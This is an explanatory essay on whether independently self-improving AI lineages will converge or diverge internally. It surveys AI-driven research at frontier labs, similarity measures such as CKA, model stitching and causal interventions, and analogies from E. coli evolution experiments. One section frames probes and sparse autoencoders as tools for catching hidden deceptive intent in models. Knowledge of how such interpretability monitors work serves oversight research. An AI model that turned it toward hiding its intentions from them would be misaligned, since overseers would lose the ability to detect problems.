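# Will independently self-improved AI lineages converge or diverge in their internals?

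## Self-improving AI lineages and what it means for their internals to converge

An AI lineage is a sequence of AI systems in which each one helped to design or train the next. Several companies now have one. Anthropic uses its Claude models to build later Claude models, and OpenAI and xAI do the same with GPT and Grok. These lineages are developing in parallel, at companies that compete and keep much of their work secret. A model's internals are everything between its input and its output, including how it processes a sentence or stores a fact. Nobody yet knows whether the internals of these lineages will become more alike or more different.

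In an AI lineage, self-improvement means that a system changes its own code, prompts, training or successor, and that later versions inherit the change. A chatbot that fixes a mistake in its draft of an essay is not self-improving in this sense, because the fix doesn't change the next version of the chatbot.

### What AI now does in building AI

Leading companies were already using their own systems to speed up research when Georgetown University's CSET published *When AI Builds AI* in January 2026, a report on an expert workshop held the previous July. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

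Code is only part of the work, and in September the company proposed broader yardsticks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and AI had some hand in more than 90% of it. About 30,000 agents were at work on the main internal platform at any one time. (An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, running code and checking the results as it goes.)

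"Leads" here means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

OpenAI's numbers support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

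People also still make the main decisions about the research. By OpenAI's account, its staff choose the research goals, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning is a very small share of what the company's agents write. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. In one experiment, it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

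How long people will keep steering the process is unclear. The companies do not agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reported that some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for AI that does the job with no human in the loop. A lineage, as defined above, needs only the weaker condition, so lineages already exist. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the design of the next, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026.

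All these figures measure quantities of work, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from them about which design choices Claude or GPT made for its successor, or whether the two made similar ones. Closer inspection has not given the public this information either. The evaluation group METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

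### Four things a system can redesign

An AI system working on its successor or itself can change the prompts and surrounding software, the training data and recipe, the architecture, or the weights. These changes affect the internals in quite different ways.

Prompts and software are the easiest to change. They include the model's standing instructions, the tools it can call, the notes it keeps between tasks, and the loop that sends a failed attempt back for another try. An agent might rewrite the tool it uses to edit files, run the old and new versions on a set of coding problems, and keep whichever scores higher. The underlying network doesn't change. Most published work on self-improving systems is of this kind, probably because a new prompt takes minutes to test, while a new frontier model takes months to train. This limits what we can learn about internals from the published work, because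 two systems that start from the same network and rewrite only their prompts still have the same network at the end, however differently they behave.

The training data is what a network learns from. The recipe is the training procedure, including the order of the data, the size of the correction after each error, and what earns a reward. A change to either affects the internals only through a new round of training, and some changes barely affect them. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Faster code lets a laboratory get more training out of the same chips, which can make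 the successor much stronger, but it does not change what the successor is meant to learn.

A network's architecture is its fixed design, meaning the types of layer it has and how they connect. Anthropic noted in June that all current frontier models use the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer of a Transformer language model first lets every position in a text draw information from earlier positions, then processes each position separately. Anthropic counts the Transformer among the few large ideas in the field's recent history, along with mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Such ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

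A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. A large model has billions of them. Any change to the data, training recipe or architecture leads to new weights, and a system could also alter them directly, for instance by averaging its own weights with those of a sibling model. Comparing weights number by number is a poor way to judge whether two models work alike, because reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Researchers therefore compare what the models compute when they process text.

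### Inside a network: the word "Paris"

Suppose a language model reads the sentence "The train from Lyon arrived in Paris". It first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. At this point the list for "Paris" is the same as it would be in "Helen left Sparta with Paris", where Paris is a Trojan prince. The list then passes through the model's layers, which are successive stages of computation, often many dozens of them. Each layer adjusts the list based on the words that came before. After some layers, the city and the prince have different lists, with the city's closer to those for London and Rome and the prince's closer to those for Hector and Achilles.

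Each number in such a list is an activation, which, unlike a weight, depends on the input. A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the whole pattern of activations that encodes the input there, so the network has one representation of "Paris" at layer 5 and another at layer 40.

We can think of a representation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space (sometimes a single unit) that stands for one recognisable property of the input. For example, there might be one direction for "capital city" and another for "in France". The point for "Paris" would lie far along both, while the point for "Lyon" would lie far along only the second. The individual axes mean little. Two networks can place Paris among the same neighbours, at the same relative distances, even if all its coordinates differ, just as two maps of a country can agree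 when one is upside down. Researchers have devised similarity scores that ignore such rotations.

A mechanism is the series of causal steps by which a network turns its representations into an output. Asked for the capital of the country that contains Lyon, a network could go from Lyon to France and then from France to Paris, or it could have memorised the pair Lyon–Paris and skip France. Researchers call a mechanism a circuit when they have traced it to the specific parts of the network that carry it out.

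A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's activations. To build one for "in France", they would run the model on thousands of sentences about places, record the list of activations h at one layer, and label each example by whether the place is in France. They would then fit weights w and a number b so that the score w·h + b is positive for places in France and negative for the others, where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

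A probe finds only the property that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts from the other end. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, often tens of thousands or more, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which almost all the coefficients a are zero. For "Paris" the few active entries might turn out to be "capital city", "in France" and something about railway journeys. Nobody supplies those labels in advance. Researchers work them out afterwards, by looking at which texts make each entry active.

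Researchers train both tools on one model's activations at one layer, so the numbers in w and the directions in the dictionary have no meaning on another model until someone establishes how the two activation spaces correspond.

### Convergence, divergence and their look-alikes

Two lineages converge if they become more alike than they were at the start, and diverge if they become less alike. More precisely, let A₀ and B₀ be the first models in the two lineages, Aₙ and Bₙ the models n generations later, and D a chosen measure of how different two models are. The lineages have converged if D(Aₙ, Bₙ) is smaller than D(A₀, B₀), and diverged if it is larger.

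Whether two lineages have converged depends on how similar their models were at the start, so it cannot be determined from today's models alone. Suppose two models share six of the ten words closest to "Paris" in their representations. Their lineages have converged if their ancestors shared only three, but diverged if their ancestors shared nine.

Shared ancestry can look like convergence, because two models may be similar only in what they inherited from a common starting model, data set or design. If two laboratories build on the same freely downloadable network, their models will resemble each other for a long time whatever the laboratories do, so the resemblance is not evidence of where separate development leads. The Transformer, for example, is common to the companies' models because the companies all took it from one published source. Laboratories can also borrow from each other later.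 If one copies another's method in the tenth generation, the measured difference between their models shrinks just as it would have if both had found the method independently. Any interpretation of the evidence therefore has to account for how much the laboratories borrow from each other.

Similar answers on familiar questions are also weak evidence of similar internals. Both of the networks imagined above, the one that goes from Lyon to Paris by way of France and the one that memorised the pair, give the right answer, so a geography test would not separate them. They might differ if they were told that France has moved its capital to Marseille and then asked about Lyon again. The two-step network finds France's capital in a separate step, which the new fact can change, while the other network has no such step.

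Internals can also be similar at one level and different at another. The table shows two hypothetical lineages, A and B, over several generations.

| Level | First generation | Several generations later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Both are ordinary Transformers | A is still a Transformer; B keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier words | Divergence |
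| Representation | The models share 4 of the 10 nearest neighbours of "Paris" | They share 7 of the 10 | Convergence |
| Mechanism | Both have memorised the pair Lyon–Paris | A now goes by way of France; B still uses the memorised pair | Divergence |
| Behaviour | They give the same answer to 60% of geography questions | They give the same answer to 95% | Convergence |

The levels constrain one another somewhat. An architecture makes some mechanisms easy to learn and others nearly impossible, and a mechanism can only use information that the representations hold. But the constraints are loose enough that whether the lineages converge depends on the level being compared.

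### Why the answer matters for safety

Researchers hope to use probes and SAEs to catch problems that don't show in a model's behaviour, such as an intention to deceive. Building these tools and testing a model's safety both take time. If lineages converge at the relevant level, a laboratory or government institute could reuse much of this work from one company's models on another's. If they diverge, each lineage will need its own tools and tests, perhaps new ones with every generation, at a time when Anthropic warns that self-accelerating models could become "more challenging for humans to understand or control". Convergence also carries a risk, because models that share their internals may share their flaws, and a failure in one company's model could then occur in the other companies' models too.

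## How to tell whether two networks have the same internals

To decide whether two lineages have converged, we need a measure of how different two models are, the D of the definition above. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes more than thirty such measures for representations alone. They vary mainly in which differences between networks they leave out, so two measures can give opposite results for the same pair. Four kinds of test matter most for convergence: linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, model stitching, and causal tests, in which researchers alter an internal state and observe the output.

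### Why comparing weights fails

The reordering of units mentioned above is enough to make a comparison of weights fail. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits, so two training runs that reached the same solution would almost certainly list its units differently. The sizes of the weights can also differ. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, and doubling all the weights into such a unit while halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output exactly the same.

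There is even more freedom where one table of weights feeds directly into another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse the simplest case, a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden representation h = W₁x, and then multiplies h by W₂ to get its output. Take any invertible matrix Q, meaning any transformation that can be undone, such as a rotation or a stretch. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is now

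W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is what it was before. Both sets of weights have changed, and so has the representation, which is now Qh.

A useful test must ignore some changes to a network's representations, but not too many. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotations and changes of overall scale, which preserve the relative distances between inputs, but should not ignore every invertible transformation. If it did, it would give the same value to practically all representations once a layer had at least as many units as there were test inputs. For example, with 1,000 test sentences and layers 4,000 units wide, practically every pair of networks would get the same score.

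### Comparing all the similarities: linear CKA

Four imaginary networks show how the tests work. Each has a layer of two units, which represents a word as a pair of numbers.

| Word | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | (3, 2) | (1, 5) |
| Lyon | (3, −2) | (2, 3) | (3, −2) | (1, −5) |
| London | (−3, 2) | (−2, −3) | (−3, −2) | (−1, −5) |
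| Leeds | (−3, −2) | (2, −3) | (−3, 2) | (−1, 5) |

In A, the first coordinate is positive for French cities and the second is positive for capitals. Rotating A by 90 degrees gives B. No word has the same coordinates in both, but the distance between any two words is unchanged. For example, Paris is 4 from Lyon and 6 from London in both.

Linear CKA detects this kind of agreement. Researchers run n inputs through two networks and record the activations at one layer of each, as tables X and Y with a row for every input and a column for every unit. They subtract each column's average from the column, then compute

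CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here YᵀX contains the dot product of every column of Y with every column of X (the sum of the two columns' entry-by-entry products), and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The top of the fraction is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. The bottom keeps the score between 0 and 1.

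The columns of A are (3, 3, −3, −3) and (2, −2, 2, −2), which already average zero. Their dot products with themselves are 36 and 16, and their dot product with each other is 0, so ‖XᵀX‖ = √(36² + 16²) = √1552. B and C give the same value for ‖YᵀY‖. The non-zero dot products between the columns of A and those of B are 36 and −16, so CKA = (36² + 16²)/1552 = 1. The only non-zero dot product between the columns of A and those of C is 36, so CKA = 36²/1552 ≈ 0.84.

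Although 0.84 is a high score, a linear probe for "capital" would work perfectly on A and could not work on C. In A, a horizontal line through the origin separates the capitals from the other two cities. In C, London and Leeds have swapped places, so the two capitals sit at opposite corners of a rectangle and no straight line separates them from the other cities. The score is still high because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most, and in both networks the direction of greatest variation separates the countries.

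The score can also fall when no useful information has been lost. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation would reduce its CKA with the original.

### Nearest neighbours and the level of chance

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a more forgiving test. For each input i, researchers find the k closest other inputs in each network, which gives two sets, N_A(i) and N_B(i). They then average the share that the sets have in common:

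overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score ignores the neighbours' distances and order. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) uses it partly because CKA is so strict. CKA also takes into account how similar each network's representations are for unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that similarity may not matter much.

With k = 1, the overlap between A and C is 100%, because Paris and Lyon are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, and so are London and Leeds. The distances still differ, since Paris is 6 from London in A and about 7.2 in C. With k = 2, the overlap drops to 50%, because the second-closest city to Paris is London in A and Leeds in C. With k = 3, it is 100% for any two networks, because each city has only three possible neighbours.

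*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks such tests by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on every set of neighbours, but A and C agree on every set of neighbours without agreeing on all distances.

Unrelated networks also share some neighbours by luck. If two representations have nothing to do with each other, each of the k neighbours in one has a k in n − 1 chance of being among the k neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore

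k/(n − 1)

as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove. For the four cities with k = 1, this is a third. With k = 2 it is two thirds, so the 50% overlap between A and C is below chance. Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models with k = 10 and n = 1,024, for which chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%. An overlap of 5% in that setting would be five times the chance level, and it would also mean that the networks shared only one neighbour in twenty. A raw score means little without its baseline.

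The choice of n also matters because it affects how fine the test is. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Back into Plato's Cave* that if k stays at 10 while the number of inputs grows, the ten closest inputs get closer and the test becomes finer. Among a thousand encyclopedia articles, the neighbours of "Paris" might be other large cities. Among a million, they might be districts of Paris, and two networks could easily agree on the cities but not on the districts.

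CKA also has a chance level, which Gröger and colleagues show is above zero for unrelated representations and rises as layers get wider relative to the number of inputs. They estimate it by repeatedly shuffling the rows of one table, so that "Paris" in one network might be paired with "Leeds" in the other, and recomputing the score each time. For A and C, the average over all 24 possible shuffles is 0.58, and a third of them score at least 0.84. With only four inputs, the apparent similarity of A and C could easily be due to chance. Researchers still dispute how much of the similarity reported for real models remains after correcting for chance.

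### Equal outputs from unlike representations

Suppose the only task is to say whether a city is in France, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Network A can divide its first number by 3, and network D can output its first number unchanged. Their outputs are identical for all four cities, yet their representations score as very different. In D, the nearest neighbour of Paris is Leeds, so the overlap with A at k = 1 is zero, and CKA is only 0.04. The scores are low because D's large second number dominates the distances between cities, even though it has no effect on the answer.

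Braun and colleagues worked out every combination of weights that lets a two-layer linear network solve a given task as well as possible, and proved that the hidden representations can take almost any shape. In one solution they chose, the hidden representations of the inputs, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted digit for any image in the training set. Two networks can also share a hidden representation but produce different outputs because their later layers use it differently.

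These results show what is possible, not what training usually produces. The digit network's representations followed the structure of the task until the researchers deliberately reshaped the network. Braun and colleagues also looked for pressures that would rule out the arbitrary solutions. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not rule them out, but robustness to noise in the weights does. In the linear networks, it fixes how similar the representations of any two inputs are, leaving only rotations and reflections free.

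Comparing networks A and D suggests why. Suppose noise changes the weight on the unused second number from 0 to 0.1 in both networks. A's answers shift by 0.2 and D's by 0.5. Large activations that serve no purpose make a network fragile, so a training method that favours small weights and activations would tend to remove them. Two laboratories that both used such a method could therefore end up with similar representations.

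### Joining two networks: model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the layers of network B up to some point, B≤, and the layers of network A after a corresponding point, A>. They join them with a small trainable map s and freeze everything else. With L for the error on a task, the stitching penalty is

min over s of L(A> ∘ s ∘ B≤) − L(A)

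where ∘ means that one part feeds into the next. A penalty near zero means that A works about as well with B's early layers as with its own.

The map has to be simple, usually linear, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. They see several advantages of stitching over CKA. It ignores information that the task does not need, and its penalty is easy to interpret because it is a drop in accuracy, such as three percentage points. It can also show that one representation is better than another, because stitching B into A may succeed where stitching A into B fails.

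But the penalty depends on the task. For the question "is it in France?", D fits into A perfectly, because a linear map can triple D's first number. If A's later layer identified capitals instead, no linear map could produce the right input for it from C or D. The table compares the other three networks with A.

| Test | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
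| Stitches into A for "in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stitches into A for "capital" | Yes | No | No |

Two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they have learned different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested stitching with image classifiers trained on handwritten digits against coloured backgrounds. One network had learned to classify by the shape of the digit and another by the colour of the background. When the two cues always went together, the early layers of the colour network could be stitched into the shape network at every point tested, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone.

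The colour network might have carried some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained another network on plain patches of colour with no digits. They stitched it into a network that had learned only from grey digits, and trained and tested the stitch on colour patches. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. They also joined the early layers of a photograph classifier to the last layer of a network trained to recognise birdsong. The combination sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong was 78%. Even random numbers, grouped into one cluster for each class, gave 100% accuracy when fed into the later layers of a photograph classifier.

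Smith and colleagues think that clustering explains most of this. If a representation already puts the inputs of each class in a tight group, a linear map can move each group to a region that the receiving network assigns to one of its own classes. Accuracy fell when they added noise to blur the clusters. In the colour-patch, birdsong and random-number experiments, unlike in ordinary stitching, the stitch learned a task that the receiving network had never been trained for. But the experiments still show that a low penalty can reflect well-separated classes, whatever those classes are. A high penalty is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a good map.

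*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to ordinary stitching ignoring which changes to an input leave each network unaffected. For example, putting a new digit on the same background affects a shape network but not a colour network. Training the stitch only to give the right final answers is too lenient, but requiring it to reproduce the receiving layer's activations exactly is too strict, because later layers may not use all of them. The paper instead proposes training the stitched network to imitate the receiving network's internal processing from the join up to its second-to-last layer.

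### Changing an internal state: causal tests

CKA and neighbour overlap describe a network's activations, whether or not the network uses them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the same is true of probes. In network A, a probe can read from the second number whether a city is a capital, but changing that number for Paris from 2 to −2 doesn't change the network's answer to "is it in France?"

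In causal tests, researchers make such changes deliberately. In an interchange intervention, they run a network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as expected. The previous section described two networks that name the capital of the country containing Lyon, one by first identifying the country as France and the other from memory. If researchers copy the part that encodes the country from a run on Leeds into a run on Lyon, the two-step network should answer London. The memorising network should still answer Paris, even if a probe could read the country from its activations.

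The score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the output of a simple causal model of the task. Here the causal model would be "find the country, then name its capital".

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to swaps between two networks. Let h₁ be a state of the first network and h₂ a state of the second. The method learns a rotation (with an overall scaling) for each, Q₁ and Q₂, so that the information to be swapped sits in the same coordinates in both. A table M of ones and zeros picks out those coordinates. The second network then continues from the altered state

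h₂′ = Q₂⁻¹[(I − M)Q₂h₂ + MQ₁h₁]

where I − M keeps the remaining coordinates as they were. In one of Grant's tasks, a network sees between 1 and 20 objects and must then produce the same number of responses. If the first network has seen seven objects and the second has seen three, a successful swap of the count should make the second network respond seven times. Grant runs the swaps in both directions, and also within each network.

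This test is harder to pass by accident than ordinary stitching, because a stitch can draw on information that the first network holds but never uses, such as the capital coordinate in A. Grant's method is designed to find information that affects behaviour in both networks. Grant used it to show that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can encode number differently depending on which counting task they learned, though all were more than 99.99% accurate.

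The result still applies only to the property researchers swapped and the inputs they tried. Swapping counts between two networks could work perfectly even if the networks represent each object's type quite differently.

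## Repeatability and chance in laboratory evolution

Biologists have long asked a similar question about living things. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He doubted "that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again" because of contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier accidents.

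Bacteria go through several generations a day and survive being frozen, so biologists can now run, on a small scale, the replay experiment that Gould thought nobody could carry out. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. They note that Gould described the replay in two ways, sometimes with life restarting from exactly the same state and sometimes from a slightly different one. Biologists have tested both versions, the first by letting identical populations evolve side by side and the second by putting populations with different histories in the same new environment.

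### Twelve populations from one ancestor

The longest-running test of what happens from an identical start began in February 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Each population lives in its own flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium, where it grows 100-fold, or about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100), before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can revive later. The populations passed 80,000 generations in August 2024.

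Mutations are random changes to the DNA. Cells whose mutations help them grow faster leave more descendants, without anyone choosing which bacteria survive. To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor and compare how fast the two grow. A fitness of 1.2 means the evolved bacteria grow 20% faster.

Fitness rose in all twelve populations, quickly at first and then more slowly. By generation 20,000, they were growing about 70% faster than the ancestor. All twelve also evolved larger cells. Most have ended up with very similar fitness, but Blount and colleagues point to small, persistent differences that suggest the populations are climbing different peaks on an "adaptive landscape". This is a map on which every possible genome is a location and its fitness is the height. Natural selection pushes a population uphill. If the landscape has many peaks, two populations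 that start at the same spot can climb different ones and reach nearly the same height.

Tenaillon and colleagues (2016) sequenced genomes from all twelve populations to test how similar their routes were. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that more than half of the mutations fell in just 2% of the genes, which would have had only about 2% of the mutations if they had been spread evenly. But two populations very rarely had exactly the same mutation. A gene is typically about a thousand DNA letters long, and changes to many different letters can have a similar effect on what the gene does.

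Fifty-seven genes had mutated repeatedly, and Lenski reported in a 2017 talk that in ten of them some of the parallel changes matched more closely, altering the same part of the protein. In eight cases the change was within eight ångströms (less than a billionth of a metre) of another molecule that the protein binds. Lenski interprets this as fine-tuning, because a mutation that simply broke the protein could have fallen almost anywhere in the gene.

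The routes also depended on earlier events. For *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced whole populations at 500-generation intervals, so they could follow mutations as they spread or died out. Several beneficial mutations often competed in a population at once. The genes in which mutations were beneficial also changed over time, partly because earlier mutations had altered the value of later ones.

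The populations diverged even in how they mutate. Half of them evolved much higher mutation rates than the ancestor. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) reports that each population had its own rates for different types of mutation, such as changes to single DNA letters, small insertions and deletions, and pieces of DNA copying themselves to new places. The populations therefore differ in which mutations they are likely to get next, as well as in those they already have. AI lineages could diverge in the same way if the models in each lineage came to propose different kinds of changes to their successors.

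### One population that grows on citrate

The biggest difference between the twelve populations involves citrate, an ingredient of the standard medium that is much more abundant in every flask than glucose. E. coli normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to help identify the species. Just before generation 31,500, one population produced cells that could, though only weakly. Around generation 33,000, cells that used citrate better took over, and the population grew several-fold. None of the other eleven had evolved the ability by generation 65,000, although it would have been very valuable to them.

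The ability might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations that had accumulated only in this population. Restarting evolution from frozen samples can help distinguish these explanations. The ability should be equally likely to reappear from any sample if it needs only the rare mutation, but more likely to reappear from later samples if it depends on earlier mutations.

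The results of these replays, which Blount, Borland and Lenski published in 2008, supported the second explanation. Blount (2011) reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that none of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells evolved the ability, and neither did any of 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. It reappeared 19 times, always in bacteria descended from generation 20,000 or later. Even in those, it arose only about once in a trillion cell divisions.

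E. coli has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. Sequencing showed that a mutation had copied the stretch of DNA containing this gene and placed the copy next to a switch that is on in oxygen. Further copies then increased citrate uptake.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton et al., 2018) investigated why this took so long. Citrate use would have given the ancestor a slight advantage, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more valuable early on, and weak citrate users couldn't compete with cells that had them. The glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some of which probably helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of glucose, made it slightly beneficial again. By then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so the citrate users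 survived long enough to improve.

History matters here because of epistasis, which means that the effect of a mutation depends on which others the cell already has. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that without epistasis, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones and there would be no meaningful contingency.

Biologists disagree about how much the evolution of citrate use depended on history. Researchers at another laboratory kept E. coli short of other food for much longer at a time, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants within 12 to 100 generations. They concluded that the ability was rare in Lenski's flasks because of the conditions there. Lenski maintains that in the long-term experiment the ability did depend on earlier mutations. Both could be right, since strong enough selection for a trait can make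 it evolve often, even if it would otherwise depend on a lucky history.

In another of the twelve populations, the group of bacteria that eventually won was less fit early on than a competing group. According to Blount and colleagues, replays showed that the winners were more likely to produce new mutations with large benefits, because of an interaction between two mutations. An AI laboratory that keeps only its best current model could similarly lose a design with more room to improve. It could also miss an architecture that helps only after several changes made for other reasons. Unlike bacteria in separate flasks, though, it could copy the architecture once a rival published it.

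### Starting from different ancestors

All twelve populations in the long-term experiment started as near-identical copies, so the experiment is more like one company starting several training projects from the same model than like rival AI laboratories. Claude, GPT and Grok began as different models, so a better comparison for them is an experiment in which populations with different ancestors evolve under the same conditions.

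Mutations are random, while an AI system changes its successor for a reason. In the comparison with evolution, this difference matters more for the role of chance than for the role of history, because the changes a designer considers also depend on the system it starts from. Mathematical models of directed redesign are a more direct way to study the difference.

In 1995, Travisano and colleagues published a method for measuring how much adaptation, chance and history each contribute to an outcome. Several different founders each start several replicate populations, which all evolve in the same new environment. Adaptation is the change in the average from the founders to their descendants. Chance accounts for differences between replicates of the same founder, since they had the same start and conditions. History accounts for lasting differences between the descendants of different founders.

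In symbols, let yᵢⱼ be the final value of a trait in replicate j of founder i. It is a sum of three parts,

yᵢⱼ = m + Hᵢ + Cᵢⱼ

where m is the overall average, Hᵢ is the lasting effect of founder i, and Cᵢⱼ is the effect of luck on that one replicate. The variance of the trait then splits into a part for history and a part for chance:

Var(y) = σ²_H + σ²_C

To estimate σ²_C, researchers calculate the variance among the replicates of each founder and average it over the founders. They then calculate

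σ²_H = (variance of the founders' group averages) − σ²_C / r

where r is the number of replicates per founder. The subtraction is necessary because the group averages would differ somewhat by luck even if the founders had no lasting effect. Researchers also measure each population several times, so that they can separate measurement error from chance.

The numbers in this table are invented. There are three founders with two replicates each, and the two traits are growth and cell size, both on an arbitrary scale.

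| Founder | Growth at the start | Growth of the two replicates at the end | Size at the start | Size of the two replicates at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 116, 120 | 60 | 58, 66 |
| 2 | 80 | 120, 124 | 80 | 78, 86 |
| 3 | 100 | 124, 128 | 100 | 98, 106 |

Average growth rises from 80 to 122, so adaptation is 42. The two replicates in each group differ by 4, so the variance due to chance, σ²_C, is 8. The group averages are 118, 122 and 126, which have a variance of 16, so the variance due to history is σ²_H = 16 − 8/2 = 12. The founders had a variance of 400, so about 97% of the original variance has gone.

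Average size rises only from 80 to 82, so adaptation is 2. The two members of each pair differ by 8, which gives σ²_C = 32. The group averages are 62, 82 and 102, with a variance of 400, so σ²_H = 400 − 32/2 = 384, and almost all of the original difference remains.

Taking square roots puts the three quantities on the same scale. For growth, adaptation is 42, history about 3.5 and chance about 2.8. For size, adaptation is 2, history about 19.6 and chance about 5.7. The descendants of founders 1 and 3 have converged in growth, where the gap between them has shrunk from 40 to 8, but not in size, where it is still 40.

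The real experiment used one clone (a group of genetically identical cells) from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. Travisano and colleagues started three populations from each clone and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The clones had evolved under the same conditions, but their initial fitness on maltose varied greatly. Their descendants rapidly converged in fitness, mostly through adaptation. Cell size, which was not under direct selection, depended more on chance and history.

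Other researchers have since used similar designs with yeast, a cyanobacterium, a disease-causing bacterium, a parasite and single-celled algae. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) summarise the results in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*. Adaptation usually has the largest effect on fitness and other traits under strong selection, while chance and history matter more for traits under weak or no selection.

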